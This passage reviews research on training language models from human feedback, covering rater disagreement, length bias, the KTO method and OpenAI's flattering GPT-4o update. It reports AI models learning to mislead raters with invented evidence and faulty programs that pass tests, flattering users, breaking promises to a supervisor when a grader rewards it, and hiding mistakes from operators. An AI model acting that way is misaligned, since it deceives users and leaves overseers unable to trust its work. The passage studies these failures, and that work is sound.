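Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the text under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. With β = 0.1, a text that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerfulness produced strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily".

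Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. In 2022 Long Ouyang and others used the same method to teach models to follow instructions, and this became the usual way to finish training a language model.

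Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For code, an automated grader can run tests. Language models also rate answers in place of people.

### How often raters agree

*TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of answers, and *PADMÉ* (2026) measured it among three people who judged 150 pairs from a data set for testing programs that evaluate AI agents. Guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

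| Study | Who judged | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two paid raters | Best of four summaries | 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | Best of four summaries | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A paid rater and a researcher | Better of two summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% |
| *TaP* | Two people | Better of two answers | Nearly 80% |
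| *PADMÉ* | Two of the three people | Better of two | 68% |

All three people agreed on 77 pairs and split two to one on the other 73, so any two of them disagreed 32.4% of the time on average. *PADMÉ* reports this as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement (1 − 0.324 / 0.5 = 0.35). On a similar scale, agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.12 to 0.63.

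If every pair had one right answer and raters made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean each rater was wrong about 13% of the time, and 68% would mean about 20%. But some disagreement is not error. Ziegler and colleagues note that even honest raters find it difficult to choose consistently when, for example, one summary omits a point and the other is clumsily written. Stiennon's researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another no more often than with the raters they had trained.

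*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should keep each person's labels instead of merging them. When labels are merged, a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether the raters were unanimous or divided. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each answer, while common data sets have about three. It found that scores from reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when answers were of similar quality.

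In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this doesn't prove they were accurate, since the agreement could reflect shared habits as well as good judgement.

Ziegler and colleagues at first asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing text. The dog trainers had similarly judged each dog against its earlier behaviour.

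### What raters reward by mistake

Ziegler's summarizing model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

Copying helps accuracy, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the model that copied was accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had imitated human summaries. But they suspected that raters checked for copying because it was quick. A majority of three raters decided each comparison, which doesn't correct the problem if all three use the same shortcut.

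Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters closely, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Summary length still explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over imitation learning. After they corrected for length, raters preferred that model's summaries to human ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

Length is not the only superficial feature that wins approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or wordy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

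### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes mistakes harder to detect. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

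In the other task, the model wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers simulated human approval by automatically rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests available.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, they judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which.

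| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong output that raters accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's correctness. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote, while its earlier faulty programs typically failed the first test.

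Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They found in the code that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only its opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound right. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of the design, although their paper does not mention this.

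Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they gave the same newer model the shortened story. They did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, for which the code had also cut short about a third of the problems. They accept that training on approval can create a reason to mislead, but think Wen's experiment exaggerates the effect.

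That criticism seems right for the question task. The results are good evidence of what happens when a model cannot find the answer and the judge cannot check it, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training creates that situation.

### "Good" and "bad" return

Users of a chatbot can easily press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the standard training methods needed comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Its name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO gives each labelled answer a value and trains the model to increase the average:

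v = σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Here r is ln(π / π₀), the measure of change used in the earlier penalty, and z estimates how far the model has moved from the original overall. The aim is to make good answers more likely and bad answers less likely, relative to that overall movement. If the model raises the probability of a good answer only through a crude overall change, z rises too and v hardly improves.

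The curve also limits the effect of suspicious labels. With β = 0.1, an answer labelled good whose r is 50 below z affects training about 1/38 as much as one at the reference point. This helps if the label was a mistake, but a correct label that is hard to learn from may also have little effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO did as well or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment it solved 53.5% of a set of mathematics problems, against 40% for DPO. It could still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. Most of the good and bad labels came from old comparisons, with the preferred answer labelled good and the rejected one bad. The results therefore show that KTO can use such labels, but not that a user's thumbs-up is as informative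 as a careful comparison.

Developers have since used KTO for other purposes. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, praise users too readily, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

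According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

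Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the company had no specific test for flattery. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up rates and preferences between answers, so they had the same weakness as the new reward signal and could not reveal it. OpenAI released the update and later said that decision was wrong.

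### Following the grader

A model may also learn, more generally, to do whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preference in both cases.

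*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results from 14 coding tests. Later model versions followed the grader more on average, with a clear increase on two of the four main tests and mixed results on the other two. Their preferences among users, company leaders and an invented European law changed little.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

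| Documents used in training | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. However, the grader was a program that scored code, and all the versions came from a single run, so the result extends to human raters only by analogy.

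### Random errors and exploited errors

A rater who errs at random and a rater whom the model has been trained to please may have the same error rate, but their errors need different remedies. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers and one rater scores each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If 25 people score every answer and make independent errors, the standard deviation of each answer's average score falls to 0.2 points, and the highest average will be about 0.5 points too high.

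Suppose every rater gives an answer 1 extra point when it contains invented statistics. The average score includes that whole point whether there are 25 scores or 2,500. Training then makes invented statistics more common because they earn reward, so the raters' error rate rises even though the raters haven't changed.

Voting can make this worse, because when each rater is more likely than not to accept a wrong answer, adding raters makes a majority more likely to accept it. Before the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward, Wen's raters accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers. After training, they accepted 70.2%. If every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each rater independently, a majority of five would have accepted 44% before training and 84% after.

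A learner can also exploit random errors if a reward model memorises a wrong label. New judgements can correct this if the raters recognise the fault. If they don't, they need more time or information, or the learner needs a signal that doesn't depend on their approval. Højmark's results suggest that the learner may also adapt to that signal's weaknesses.

Most simulated teachers with a fixed error rate do not reproduce this problem. When a program reverses 20% of its answers at random, the learner cannot cause errors that favour it.

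### When the outcome is visible

A person teaching an agent to control a pendulum can see whether the rod is upright, and the agent cannot use words to persuade them that it is. Physical control should therefore offer fewer opportunities to win approval for a failure. Chandna's result also suggests this, since the model learned to answer correctly when it and its judge could both see the whole story. But these language experiments did not involve robots, and people can still misjudge what they see, as Ibarz's raters did with clips that looked like exploration. A loose grip or a partly connected plug may also not be visible on camera.

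The effect of a consistent error in human feedback also depends on how the agent uses that feedback. An agent trained on preferences gets more reward by exploiting the error. In corrective COACH, the agent gets no reward for pleasing the teacher, so it has no incentive to provoke another wrong correction.

Takeovers can restore that incentive, because a robot that learns with RLIF to avoid them can succeed either by doing the task well or by making its mistakes where the operator does not notice them.
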